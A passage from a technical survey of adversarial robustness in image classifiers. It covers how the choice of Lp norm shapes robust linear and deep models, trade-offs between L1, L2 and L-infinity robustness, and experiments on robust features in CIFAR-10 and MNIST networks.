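Under L-infinity, the requirement is eight steps regardless of the feature's size. A faint tint over the whole picture can be robust under L1 and L2 but useless under L-infinity, and the reverse can be true of a small, high-contrast patch. The L-infinity and L1 requirements are equal for a feature covering about 382 values, a number that depends on the budgets as well as the norms.

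A defender can make the signal sparse instead of the weights. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) proves that, for linear classifiers with random weights, its sparsity-based defence reduces the damage from an attack to roughly $K/N$ of its undefended level with high probability. Here $N$ is the signal's dimension and $K$ is its sparsity, the number of components needed to represent it.

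### How this differs from a weight penalty

Statisticians had long added the norm of the weights to a training loss to prevent overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that this penalty is equivalent to a particular kind of attacker. A support vector machine, or SVM, is a linear classifier that trains on the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - \text{margin})$. Let $m_i$ be the margin on training example $i$ and $m_i(\delta_i)$ the margin after a perturbation $\delta_i$. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, then

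$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_p \le c}\; \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - m_i(\delta_i)\big) = c\,\|w\|_q + \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - m_i).$$

The attacker here has one budget $c$ for the whole training set. The data are not separable, so some example is already misclassified, and its loss rises by one for every unit its margin falls. The attacker can raise the loss by at most $c\|w\|_q$, by using the whole budget on that example. If the data were separable, the attacker might have to use part of the budget before any example's loss started to rise, and the penalty would overstate the increase in loss.

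Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used this result to choose an L-infinity penalty on the weights against an L1 attacker and an L1 penalty against an L-infinity attacker. They tested SVMs with several penalties on spam and on malicious PDF files. The spam attacker added or removed a few words, while the PDF attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. In both tests, the classifier with the L-infinity penalty was the most secure, and its performance fell more slowly as the attacker changed more features.

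Demontis and colleagues measured how evenly a classifier spreads its weights with $\|w\|_1 / (d\|w\|_\infty)$, which is 1 when all weights have the same size and $1/d$ when only one is nonzero. On the PDF files, this measure didn't always rank the classifiers correctly by security. A classifier with a mixed L1 and L-infinity penalty was more secure than the standard SVM despite having less even weights. The researchers attribute this to the attacker being unable to remove keywords, which the measure does not take into account. Their attacks used L1 and L2, so they tested only half of the predicted relationship.

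Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, give some evidence for the other half. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. An earlier version had an error rate of 99% under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.25. An L1 penalty on the weights reduced this to 43%, while an L2 penalty of the same nominal strength reduced it only to 64%. The error on clean images was about 4% for both. A much stronger L1 penalty cut the error under attack to 25%, but they doubted that such a model would be robust in general. They preferred L2 because they thought a good score against one attack at one budget could come from overfitting to that threat model.

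Adversarial training differs from the attack in Xu and colleagues' result because every image gets its own full budget. For logistic regression, the adversarial loss on one image is

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\epsilon\|w\|_q - y(w \cdot x + b)\right)\right),$$

while ordinary regularisation gives

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(-y(w \cdot x + b)\right)\right) + \lambda\|w\|_q.$$

The ordinary penalty grows with $\|w\|_q$ at the same rate $\lambda$ however well the classifier does. In the adversarial loss, the norm is inside the logarithm. For a fixed clean margin, increasing $\|w\|_q$ raises the loss at a rate of $\epsilon$ times the probability the model assigns to the wrong class under the worst perturbation. This rate is $0.5\epsilon$ at a worst-case margin of 0, about $0.05\epsilon$ at 3, and about $0.0025\epsilon$ at 6. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this for the L-infinity case and concluded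 that L1 weight decay is more pessimistic than adversarial training, because it still penalizes the weights when the margin is large.

The image's influence on the weights shrinks at the same rate, so an image that the model classifies confidently even under attack has very little influence, though never zero. If every training image has a positive worst-case margin, doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles all of these margins and lowers the loss, so adversarial training puts no limit on the size of the weights. It still affects their direction, which is all that matters for the decision boundary, because multiplying $w$ and $b$ by a positive constant doesn't move the boundary.

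None of this helps when the budget is too large for the data, because the worst-case margins then stay small or negative and the penalty remains near full strength. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training makes underfitting worse in this case. In Galloway and colleagues' geometric description, adversarial training shifts the data relative to the loss, while weight decay rescales the loss. The shift is the same size however far an image starts from the boundary, which they think may limit adversarial training to small perturbations.

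A weight penalty is an even worse substitute for adversarial training when there are more classes or layers. With more classes, it overestimates the damage an attacker can do because it treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, although a single perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class. The overestimate grows with several layers. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained an MNIST network against an L-infinity budget of 0.25, but an L1 penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left it with more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller penalties allowed it to train but gave no benefit.

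The fading also depends on the loss. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study linear models that predict a number instead of a class. With a squared loss and a prediction error of $r$ on the clean input, the adversarial loss is

$$\left(|r| + \epsilon\|w\|_q\right)^2 = r^2 + 2\epsilon|r|\,\|w\|_q + \epsilon^2\|w\|_q^2.$$

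The model can't avoid the penalty by scaling up its weights, because a larger prediction isn't necessarily better here. The last term remains even when the model fits the example exactly.

The effect of the norm on the weights is easy to see in regression. On medical data from 442 patients with ten measurements each, L-infinity adversarial training set some weights to exactly zero and gave almost the same solutions as the Lasso, the standard regression method with an L1 penalty. L2 adversarial training gave solutions close to those of ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm of the weights and keeps them all nonzero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to these methods for part of the range of perturbation budgets, under conditions on the data.

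When there are more inputs than training examples, many sets of weights usually fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that below a certain budget, adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. The Lasso and ridge regression reach their minimum-norm solutions only as their penalties shrink to zero. For example, suppose the only training example has an input of Euclidean length 1 and a target of 1, and let the weights be $\alpha$ times the input. Under an L2 attack with budget $\epsilon$, the worst-case error is $|1-\alpha| + \epsilon|\alpha|$. This is smallest at $\alpha = 1$, an exact fit, when $\epsilon < 1$, and at $\alpha = 0$ when $\epsilon > 1$. Ridge regression would instead shrink $\alpha$ gradually as its penalty grows.

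The norm used in training may also differ from the attacker's. If the model has the smallest L2 norm but the attacker uses L-infinity, the upper bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The actual damage may grow more slowly, but the bound is consistent with earlier examples in which adding inputs made such models less robust.

### From linear weights to deep features

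The claim that the norm selects what a deep network learns rests on four premises.

1. *A perturbation within the budget can lower a linear score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_q$.* This is a theorem.
2. *Adversarial training of a linear model favours weights with a small dual norm.* Theory and experiments both support this. It requires data that offer a choice, since every norm leads to the same classifier if only one input carries any signal.
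3. *A trained network is nearly linear in its input within the ball.* An attack would then lower the margin by about $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the margin's gradient, and training would favour a small dual norm for that gradient. This seems reasonable for many adversarially trained models, whose L-infinity perturbations stay close to the corners of the ball. Tramèr and Boneh also found that mixing two L_p attacks on CIFAR-10 networks gained nothing over choosing the better one, as expected for a locally linear model. But it fails for models that mask their gradients or suffer catastrophic overfitting.
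4. *A network reduces the dual norm of its gradient by learning different features.* No theorem establishes this, and it is the step that needs evidence.

A linear model can only reweight its fixed inputs, but a deep network builds its own features, which Ilyas and colleagues identify with the activations in its second-to-last layer. Each activation can depend on thousands of pixel values, while the norm limits changes to the pixels. A network could have a sparse gradient on every image and still use every part of the picture across a dataset, because the important pixels can differ between images.

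A network can also reduce its gradient without changing what it detects. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can be constant around each training image and still give different answers for different images. For example, the MNIST filters with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 block small changes to background pixels, but the network may still detect the same pen strokes as before.

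Some perturbations may not involve useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots specific to one set of weights. Training that removed only these blind spots would make a network more robust without changing its features.

Part of the argument also holds for nonlinear models. In the example with 101 coordinates, an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.1 can set all the weak coordinates to zero for either class, so no function of those coordinates alone can recover the label. An L1 attacker with a budget of 1 can do the same to the strong coordinate. The norm therefore limits which information any robust model can depend on, but photographs don't divide so neatly into strong and weak coordinates. Supporting the fourth premise would require an experiment that trains the same architecture on the same images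 against attacks under different norms. The results would have to show that the networks respond to different properties of the images, not just less steeply to the same ones.

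## When robustness under one norm costs robustness under another

At the budgets in the example with 101 coordinates, no linear classifier in the table was robust under both L1 and L-infinity. For a noisy version of the task, Tramèr and Boneh prove a bound that applies to every kind of model, including two-stage defences, so a more flexible model can't avoid the trade-off there either. They call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

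Image classifiers trained against one norm usually do much worse under another. This could be due to the same conflict, or just to a lack of training against the other norm.

### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh borrow their task from Tsipras and colleagues, who had used it to show a trade-off between accuracy on clean data and robustness under L-infinity. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d+1$ values:

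$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1).$$

The strong feature $x_0$ usually equals the label. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta$ in the positive class or $-\eta$ in the negative class. All the features are independent given the label. Tramèr and Boneh set $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for a constant $\alpha$, so each weak feature carries less information as $d$ grows, but the total across them stays the same.

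With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label with 51.2% accuracy. The sum of all the weak features has a mean of 300 or −300, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower every weak feature of a positive example by 0.06, which moves each feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 and the mean of their sum from 300 to −300. The accuracy of the sum falls to 0.13%, although each change is tiny compared with the noise in the feature. The L1 norm of this perturbation is 600. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can lower the sum by only 2, which hardly affects its accuracy, but that budget is exactly enough to change $x_0$ from 1 to −1.

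The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers when $p_0 = 0.95$.

| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, budget 0.06 | L1, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.86% |
| Best possible on clean data | 99.95% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier in the third row weights each feature by how much evidence it gives about the label. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the weak features, so the classifier fails under L-infinity almost as badly as an unweighted sum of the weak features does. Ordinary training on this task would push a model toward this classifier.

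### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$ and an L1 budget of 2. For any classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least one half. This holds for every $p_0$ and $\alpha$, regardless of the classifier's complexity or the amount of training data.

The proof needs only two attacks. The L-infinity attack subtracts $2y\eta$ from every weak feature and leaves $x_0$ unchanged. The L1 attack changes only $x_0$, replacing it with $-x_0$, which is a change of size 2.

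1. Apply the L-infinity attack to positive examples. The strong feature still looks positive, since it equals $+1$ with probability $p_0$. The weak features now have a mean of $-\eta$, as in the negative class.
2. Apply the L1 attack to negative examples. The strong feature was −1 with probability $p_0$ and is now $+1$ with that probability, so it looks positive. The weak features still have a mean of $-\eta$.
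3. These two groups have exactly the same distribution. Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers "positive" on an input from it. That answer is right for the attacked positive examples and wrong for the attacked negative ones.
4. The remaining two groups, negative examples under the L-infinity attack and positive examples under the L1 attack, also match each other. In both, the strong feature looks negative and the weak ones look positive. Let $b$ be the probability that the classifier answers "positive" here.

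Since the two classes are equally common, the accuracies are

$$A_\infty = \tfrac12\left[a + (1-b)\right], \qquad A_1 = \tfrac12\left[b + (1-a)\right], \qquad A_\infty + A_1 = 1.$$

When the classifier gains accuracy under one attack, it loses the same amount under the other. An attacker who can choose any perturbation within the budget does at least as well as these two attacks, so the two robust accuracies add up to at most 100% and the average error is at least 50%. The last two columns of the table never add up to more than 100%. Union accuracy can't exceed the average of the two, so it is at most 50%.

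The third step depends on the features being independent given the label. Suppose $x_0$ tended to be wrong on the same examples where the weak features were misleading. Reversing $x_0$ would then also reverse its correlation with the weak features, while shifting the weak features would not. The two attacked groups would no longer match, so a classifier could tell them apart.

For a task with $C$ classes, Tramèr and Boneh call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if every model's average error against them is at least $1/C$. With two classes, this threshold is the error rate of guessing. With ten classes, it is only 10%, while guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so for CIFAR-10 the definition would count pairs of attacks as mutually exclusive even when a model can resist both quite well.

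### Other pairs of norms

The same proof works for any two attacks if one is large enough to reverse the strong feature and the other is large enough to reverse all the weak ones. Reversing the strong feature takes a perturbation of size 2 in every norm. The size needed to reverse the weak features depends heavily on the norm, as the table shows for $\alpha = 3$.

| Norm | Cost with 10,000 weak features | Cost with 1,000,000 weak features |
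|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| L3 | 1.29 | 0.6 |
| L2 | 6 | 6 |
| L1.5 | 27.8 | 60 |
| L1 | 600 | 6,000 |

Tramèr and Boneh extend their result to every pair of dual norms L_p and L_q with $p$ below 2. If there are enough weak features, only they are robust under L_p, and only the strong feature is robust under L_q.

When $p$ is close to 2, this trade-off requires many weak features. For example, L1.5 and L3 are dual norms, and with 10,000 weak features an L3 attacker needs a budget of 1.29 to reverse them all. That budget is also enough to push the strong feature, $x_0$, from 1 past zero, so no classifier based on either kind of feature alone is robust under L3. With a million weak features, the attacker needs only 0.6 to reverse them all, which is too little to change the sign of $x_0$. A classifier can then rely either on $x_0$, which is robust under L3, or on the weak features,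 which are robust under L1.5.

Norms don't have to be duals to conflict in this way. Replacing $x_0$ with $-x_0$ is also a change of L2 norm 2, so on this task an L2 budget of 2 and an L-infinity budget of 0.06 are mutually exclusive. A classifier could resist the L-infinity attack alone by using the sign of $x_0$, or the L2 attack alone by using the sum of the weak features, which keeps 84% accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh also cite an earlier proof of a trade-off between L-infinity and L2 robustness, for two classes that lie on concentric spheres.

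L1 and L2 robustness don't conflict in this way here. Reversing the weak features takes a perturbation with an L2 norm of 6, and an attacker allowed a perturbation that large can easily reverse the strong feature instead.

### Smaller budgets and non-linear classifiers

The conflict disappears when either budget is small enough. If the L1 budget is below 1, the attacker can't change the sign of $x_0$, so the classifier that uses only $x_0$ keeps its 95% accuracy under both attacks. If the L-infinity budget is 0.015 instead of 0.06, the mean of the weak sum falls only from 300 to 150, and the classifier that uses the sum keeps about 93% accuracy under both.

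These changes can be abrupt. The strong-feature classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to zero as the L1 budget rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Whether robustness appears to carry over from L-infinity to L1 therefore depends on which budget is tested, so comparing norms at a single budget for each gives only weak evidence about the norms.

Between these extremes, Tramèr and Boneh give a setting in which a non-linear classifier resists both attacks but no linear classifier can. They use $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0 \approx 0.977$, with an L1 budget of 3 and an L-infinity budget of $1.5\eta$, which is too small to fully reverse the weak features. With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta$ is 0.02 and the L-infinity budget is 0.03.

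First take a linear classifier with the score $a x_0 + 0.02\sum_i x_i$. On a typical positive example, the first term is $a$ and the second averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2. The L-infinity attack lowers the second term by 6, for an average score of about $a - 2$. The L1 attack uses its whole budget on $x_0$ and lowers the first term by $3a$, for an average score of $4 - 2a$. No value of $a$ makes both averages positive, because the first requires $a > 2$ and the second requires $a < 2$.

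The non-linear classifier replaces $a x_0$ with $3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0)$, which cannot fall below −3 however far the attacker pushes $x_0$. Under L-infinity, the average score is $3 + 4 - 6 = 1$. Under L1, the attacker needs just over 1 of its budget to change the sign of $x_0$. Using the remaining 2 on the weak features lowers their term by only 0.04, so the average score is $-3 + 4 - 0.04 = 0.96$.

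The classifier now has a positive average score under both attacks, and its union accuracy is about 67%. This is close to its accuracy under each attack alone, because both attacks succeed when the weak features give little support to the correct class.

Tramèr and Boneh state that the union accuracy is at least 65% whenever $d$ is 200 or more. Their calculation assumes that changing the sign of $x_0$ costs the L1 attacker 2, but anything over 1 is enough. With that correction, union accuracy at $d = 200$ is about 63%, and it reaches 65% only from roughly 750 weak features upward. The main conclusion survives, because the classifier still does much better than guessing. (It does so only against an attacker who has to pick one of the two norms, since mixing part of each budget erases all information about the label.)

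The non-linear classifier does well because it limits how much any one input can influence the decision. A deep network can learn such limits, so a trade-off that is strict for linear models may be much milder for networks.

### Models trained on one norm

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks against one norm at a time and tested them against the others. On CIFAR-10 they used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, both smaller than the usual ones. On MNIST the budgets were 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images. An image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack they tried in that norm.

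| Dataset | Trained against | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | – | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – | 53.1 |
| MNIST | Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
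| MNIST | L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |

On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training raised accuracy under L1 attack from 0.0% to 16.4%, and L1 training raised accuracy under L-infinity attack from 0.0% to 53.4%. The L-infinity model still loses almost 55 points of accuracy when the attacker switches to L1. Across both datasets, training under one norm lowered accuracy under another in only one case, from 12.4% to 12.1%, a difference of three images. Clean accuracy fell more, by 3.7 to 4.9 points on CIFAR-10.

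This table therefore shows that robustness under one norm carries over poorly, or not at all, to another. It doesn't show that gaining one reduces the other. Tramèr and Boneh note, however, that other researchers have sometimes found models that became more vulnerable to one type of perturbation as they became more robust to another.

How well robustness carries over from one norm to another depends on the pair. On MNIST, the L1 model keeps 50.6% under L2 and the L2 model keeps 68.0% under L1, but both have almost no robustness under L-infinity. In the toy task, too, L-infinity conflicts with L1 and L2, which do not conflict with each other.

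The budgets probably also explain part of this. On MNIST, an L-infinity perturbation that changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an L1 norm of 235, which is 23.5 times the L1 budget. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding perturbation has an L1 norm of 48, about six times the L1 budget. The mismatch was much larger on MNIST, where the L1-trained model had 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, than on CIFAR-10, where it had 53.4%.

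Of the 534 CIFAR-10 images that the L1 model classified correctly under L-infinity attacks, it also classified 531 correctly under L1 attacks. Its lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks comes from additional failures on images that it classifies correctly under L1 attacks.

Weak attacks would have made the L-infinity model on MNIST look more robust to L2 perturbations than it is, because it masks its gradients. Under L2 PGD alone, it did better than the model trained against L2, which kept 74.7%. Under the gradient-free attack, the L2 model kept 81.7% and did far better than the L-infinity model. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based L1 attacks were much stronger than the gradient-free one, so there is no similar sign of gradient masking, and the 16.4% is easier to trust.

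### Evidence from larger collections of models

On ImageNet, too, models trained on one type of perturbation were not robust to others, according to a comparison of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks that Tramèr and Boneh cite. It didn't include models trained on several types, so it couldn't show whether one model could resist them all.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models under several norms. All ten came from the L-infinity ranking of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness, where they had between 43% and 71% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Their accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over the norms than under L-infinity alone, and 23.5 points lower under each model's weakest norm. L1 was the weakest norm for all four models whose results Talluri shows separately.

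The direction of this result fits the other evidence, but the sizes of the drops are hard to interpret. The setup lists five L-infinity budgets, five L2 budgets and four L1 budgets from 1 to 10, but doesn't say which ones produced the averages. The ten models average about 64% on the leaderboard, so a drop of 23.5 points leaves roughly 40%. Croce and Hein's L-infinity-trained network kept only 7.7% at an L1 budget of 12. That was a different network, but the gap is large enough that Talluri's L1 test was probably much easier, either because it used a smaller budget or because it relied on a single attack. The abstract also describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, while the results give 11.2 points for that gap. The worst-norm figure is also more lenient than union accuracy, since an image that fails under one norm can still count as correct under another.

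The norm also affects which model looks best. Scionis and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 models separately under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, and the ranking differed between norms. Within each norm, the ranking stayed nearly the same across the three tiers of their evaluation, so noise in the attacks is unlikely to explain the differences between norms.

### Conflict or missing training

On CIFAR-10, at Tramèr and Boneh's perturbation budgets, most of the gap comes from not training against the other norm. The smaller part that remains could reflect a real conflict between robustness under the two norms.

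The total conflict of the toy task clearly doesn't occur on CIFAR-10. In the toy task, the two robust accuracies can't add up to more than 100%, but those of the L1-trained CIFAR-10 model add up to 119.6%. That model classified 53.1% of the images correctly under both attacks, with ten classes to choose from. People can still recognise most images after either kind of perturbation, so a classifier that resists both should be possible in principle. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and suggest only that current models may rely on superficial patterns that share some of that distribution's properties.

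If there were no trade-off, a single model could match each specialist on that specialist's norm. The specialists reach 71.0% under L-infinity and 66.2% under L1, so union accuracy could be as high as 66.2% if every image the model fails on under L-infinity is also one it fails on under L1. The L-infinity specialist is 50 points short of that. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a model of the same type on both attacks, it reached 61.1%, which closed about 45 of the 50 points. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the remaining five-point gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On MNIST, models trained on all three norms fell much further short of the specialists, partly because they masked their gradients.

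*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) supports the same reading with certified lower bounds on robust accuracy. It took models that were already robust under one norm and briefly fine-tuned them for several, which significantly raised their union robustness. Gradient masking can't explain the improvement, because certified bounds don't depend on attacks failing. If the original models had already reached a hard limit, a little extra training should not have helped much.

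Other researchers treat the conflict as more basic. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes a fundamental limit for mutually exclusive perturbations, where improving robustness to one attack inevitably reduces robustness to the other. It also reports that when an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model was trained on different attacks, the changes in its robustness added up to a net loss.

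Those measured effects were asymmetric, unlike the trade-off in the theorem, where a classifier loses under one attack whatever it gains under the other. Training on L_p attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which alter an image in more natural ways, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce L_p robustness. The study also found a negative marginal gain from training on pixel attacks, and suggests that the model's starting weights were far from a stable region for the robust loss. Some of the net loss may therefore come from difficult optimisation rather than incompatibility between the attacks.

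The cause of the remaining five-point loss on CIFAR-10 is still an open question. Tramèr and Boneh report that their models trained on two attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so the models had enough capacity to fit the data and failed only on new images. They suspect that the models memorised more because they failed to learn features robust to both attacks.

In the toy task, a large enough network could also memorise a finite training set and withstand both attacks on every example in it. With 10,000 weak features, two examples from different classes typically differ by about 1.1 on each feature, which is far too much for either attacker to remove. On attacked new examples, the network would still do no better than guessing, however much training data it had. If more training data closed the gap between multi-norm models and specialists on CIFAR-10, then a shortage of data,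 rather than the theorem, would explain the gap.

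## What networks learn when trained against one norm

A deep network could become robust by switching from image patterns that a small perturbation can reverse to more stable ones, or by keeping the same patterns and responding less sharply when the pixels change. Experiments on trained networks give fairly good evidence that adversarial training changes which patterns a network uses. The evidence that the choice of norm matters is much weaker, because most of these experiments used only one norm.

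### Training on images rebuilt from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues asked whether a network could become robust from its training data alone, with no attacks during training. They started with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 under L2, with a budget of 0.5. They treated the activations in its second-to-last layer, written $g(x)$, as the features it uses, and built a new dataset from them. For each training image $x$, they

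1. picked another training image $x_0$ at random, regardless of its label
2. changed $x_0$ by gradient descent for 1,000 steps to minimise $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$, where $x_r$ is the changed image
3. added $x_r$ to the new dataset with the label of $x$.

The rebuilt image has roughly the same activations as $x$. Its other features come from $x_0$, which is unrelated to the label, so a network can't learn anything useful from them. This assumes that the descent doesn't change those features, which is hard to check directly.

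They then trained a new network normally on these images. As a control, they built a second dataset from the activations of a normally trained network. The table gives percent accuracy on the original test images.

| Training | Clean | L2, budget 0.25 | L2, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
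| The same, but starting from noise instead of $x_0$ | 84.1 | 48.3 | 29.4 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robust network's images gave 48% robust accuracy at the smaller budget, compared with under 5% for training on the original images. Stronger attacks, including PGD with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the figure by at most two points. The control had almost no robustness, so the rebuilding procedure doesn't produce robustness by itself. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the first, so the images probably don't just encode the first network's weights.

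At a perturbation budget of 0.25, the new network kept 77.3% accuracy on its training images, 62.5% on unseen images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. The drop in robustness therefore comes partly from overfitting and partly from the difference between rebuilt and real images.

When the descent started from noise, matching the robust network's activations produced an image that resembled the original, but matching the standard network's activations did not. A standard network can therefore have nearly the same activations for two images that look nothing alike, while the robust network's activations determine much more of what a person sees in the image.

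### Learning from perturbed images with wrong labels

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the perturbations themselves contain useful features. They attacked a standard network using L2 PGD with a budget of 0.5, pushing each training image toward a chosen wrong class, and then relabelled the image with that class. Every label in the new dataset looks wrong to a person. They trained a network normally on this dataset and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

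When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, using a perturbation budget of 3, the accuracy was 87.9%.

The random version has a loophole, because a perturbation might also shift the robust features a little toward the new class, and the network could learn from that shift. In a 2019 reply in the journal *Distill*, which Ilyas and colleagues cite, Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy.

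A second version closes the loophole by always using the next class in the list, so that every picture of a dog has the label "frog". A network that learned from the visible dog would call new dogs frogs. The trained network instead classified 43.7% of test images correctly and gave the shifted label on only 16.2%. When the perturbations came from a robust network, the trained network classified only 5.8% correctly and gave the shifted label on 65.5%. The robust network's perturbations evidently contained little that could outweigh the visible object in training.

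This is strong evidence that small perturbations can carry patterns that also predict the label of unaltered images. But the patterns are non-robust under L2 at a budget of 0.5, and the experiment can't show that they are non-robust under other norms. Garaev and colleagues measured norm ratios from 4.6 to 14.4 on a regular ResNet-50. If those ratios also hold at a budget of 0.5, the largest change in each perturbation is between about 0.035 and 0.11, so every perturbation would lie outside the usual L-infinity ball of 0.031. An L-infinity attacker might still reverse the same patterns by changing many more pixels, but that would need a separate test.

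### Robust datasets from L2 and L-infinity networks

Garaev and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 twice, starting from noise each time, once using a ResNet-50 trained against L2 perturbations and once using a ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity perturbations. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on each dataset in the standard way. This is one of the few experiments that can compare what networks learn when trained against two different norms.

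| Network | Clean | L2 PGD, 0.25 | L2 PGD, 0.5 | L-infinity PGD, 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-trained | 91 | 82 | 75 | 54 |
| Ordinary training on its rebuilt images | 81.3 | 48.3 | 20.2 | 16.8 |
| L-infinity-trained | 87 | 81.3 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Ordinary training on its rebuilt images | 73 | 41.4 | 19.5 | 15.5 |

At the smaller L2 budget, the first rebuilt dataset gave almost exactly the 48.3% robust accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. At the larger budget it gave 20.2%, below their 29.4% for images started from noise.

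Garaev and colleagues conclude that attacks do not exploit only non-robust features, since a network trained on a "robust" dataset still fails. This doesn't quite follow, for two reasons. The source network misclassifies a quarter of the images under L2 PGD at 0.5, so some of the features it passes on are fragile. Also, a feature is robust only within a given perturbation budget, and the L-infinity perturbations can be almost three times as large in L2 norm as those the L2 network was trained on.

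The L2-trained source network does 21 points better under L2 PGD at 0.5 than under L-infinity PGD, while the L-infinity-trained one does 2 points worse. The new networks trained on the two datasets hardly differ in this respect, since both do slightly better under the L2 attack, by 3.4 and 4.0 points. If each source network had passed on features suited to its own norm, the new networks should have differed in the same way as the source networks.

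Any robustness transferred through the images was much the same for both norms. The two source networks may share most of their robust features, and rebuilding the images may have removed the norm-specific ones. The robust accuracies may also be too low to show much difference. The experiment used one network per dataset and only five steps for the L-infinity attack, so the result is suggestive at best.

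The study's other attacks provide little further evidence. Its L1 budget was 0.5, about one twenty-fourth of the usual one, and none of the four networks, source or new, lost any accuracy under it. In a further test on Inception V3, a larger architecture, the network trained on rebuilt images kept 88% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps at an L2 budget of 45, but fell to 49% under a single step at a budget of 0.25. A larger budget and more steps can't make a properly working attack weaker, so the PGD figures for that network don't measure its robustness.

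### Robustness from thresholds on MNIST

An L-infinity-trained network on MNIST shows that robustness can come from something much less interesting than better features. Earlier sections described how its first layer ignores small changes to dark pixels and so hides the gradient from L1 and L2 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found the mechanism by looking at the layer's filters. All of them have very small weights except for three, and each of those three has a single large weight. A filter with one weight looks at one pixel at a time, so these three simply apply a threshold to the image. For the network from Mądry and colleagues, their outputs for a pixel value $x$ are approximately

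$$\max(0,\; 0.6(x-0.3)), \qquad \max(0,\; 1.34(x-0.3)), \qquad \max(0,\; 0.86(x-0.7)).$$

The thresholds protect the pen strokes as well as the background. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can lower a stroke pixel only from 1 to 0.7. The first two outputs fall from 0.42 to 0.24 and from 0.94 to 0.54, but they stay clearly above zero, so the network can still tell stroke from background. But an L1 attacker with a budget of 10 can raise ten background pixels to 1, where each gives the same outputs as a real pen stroke. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can do this to four pixels.

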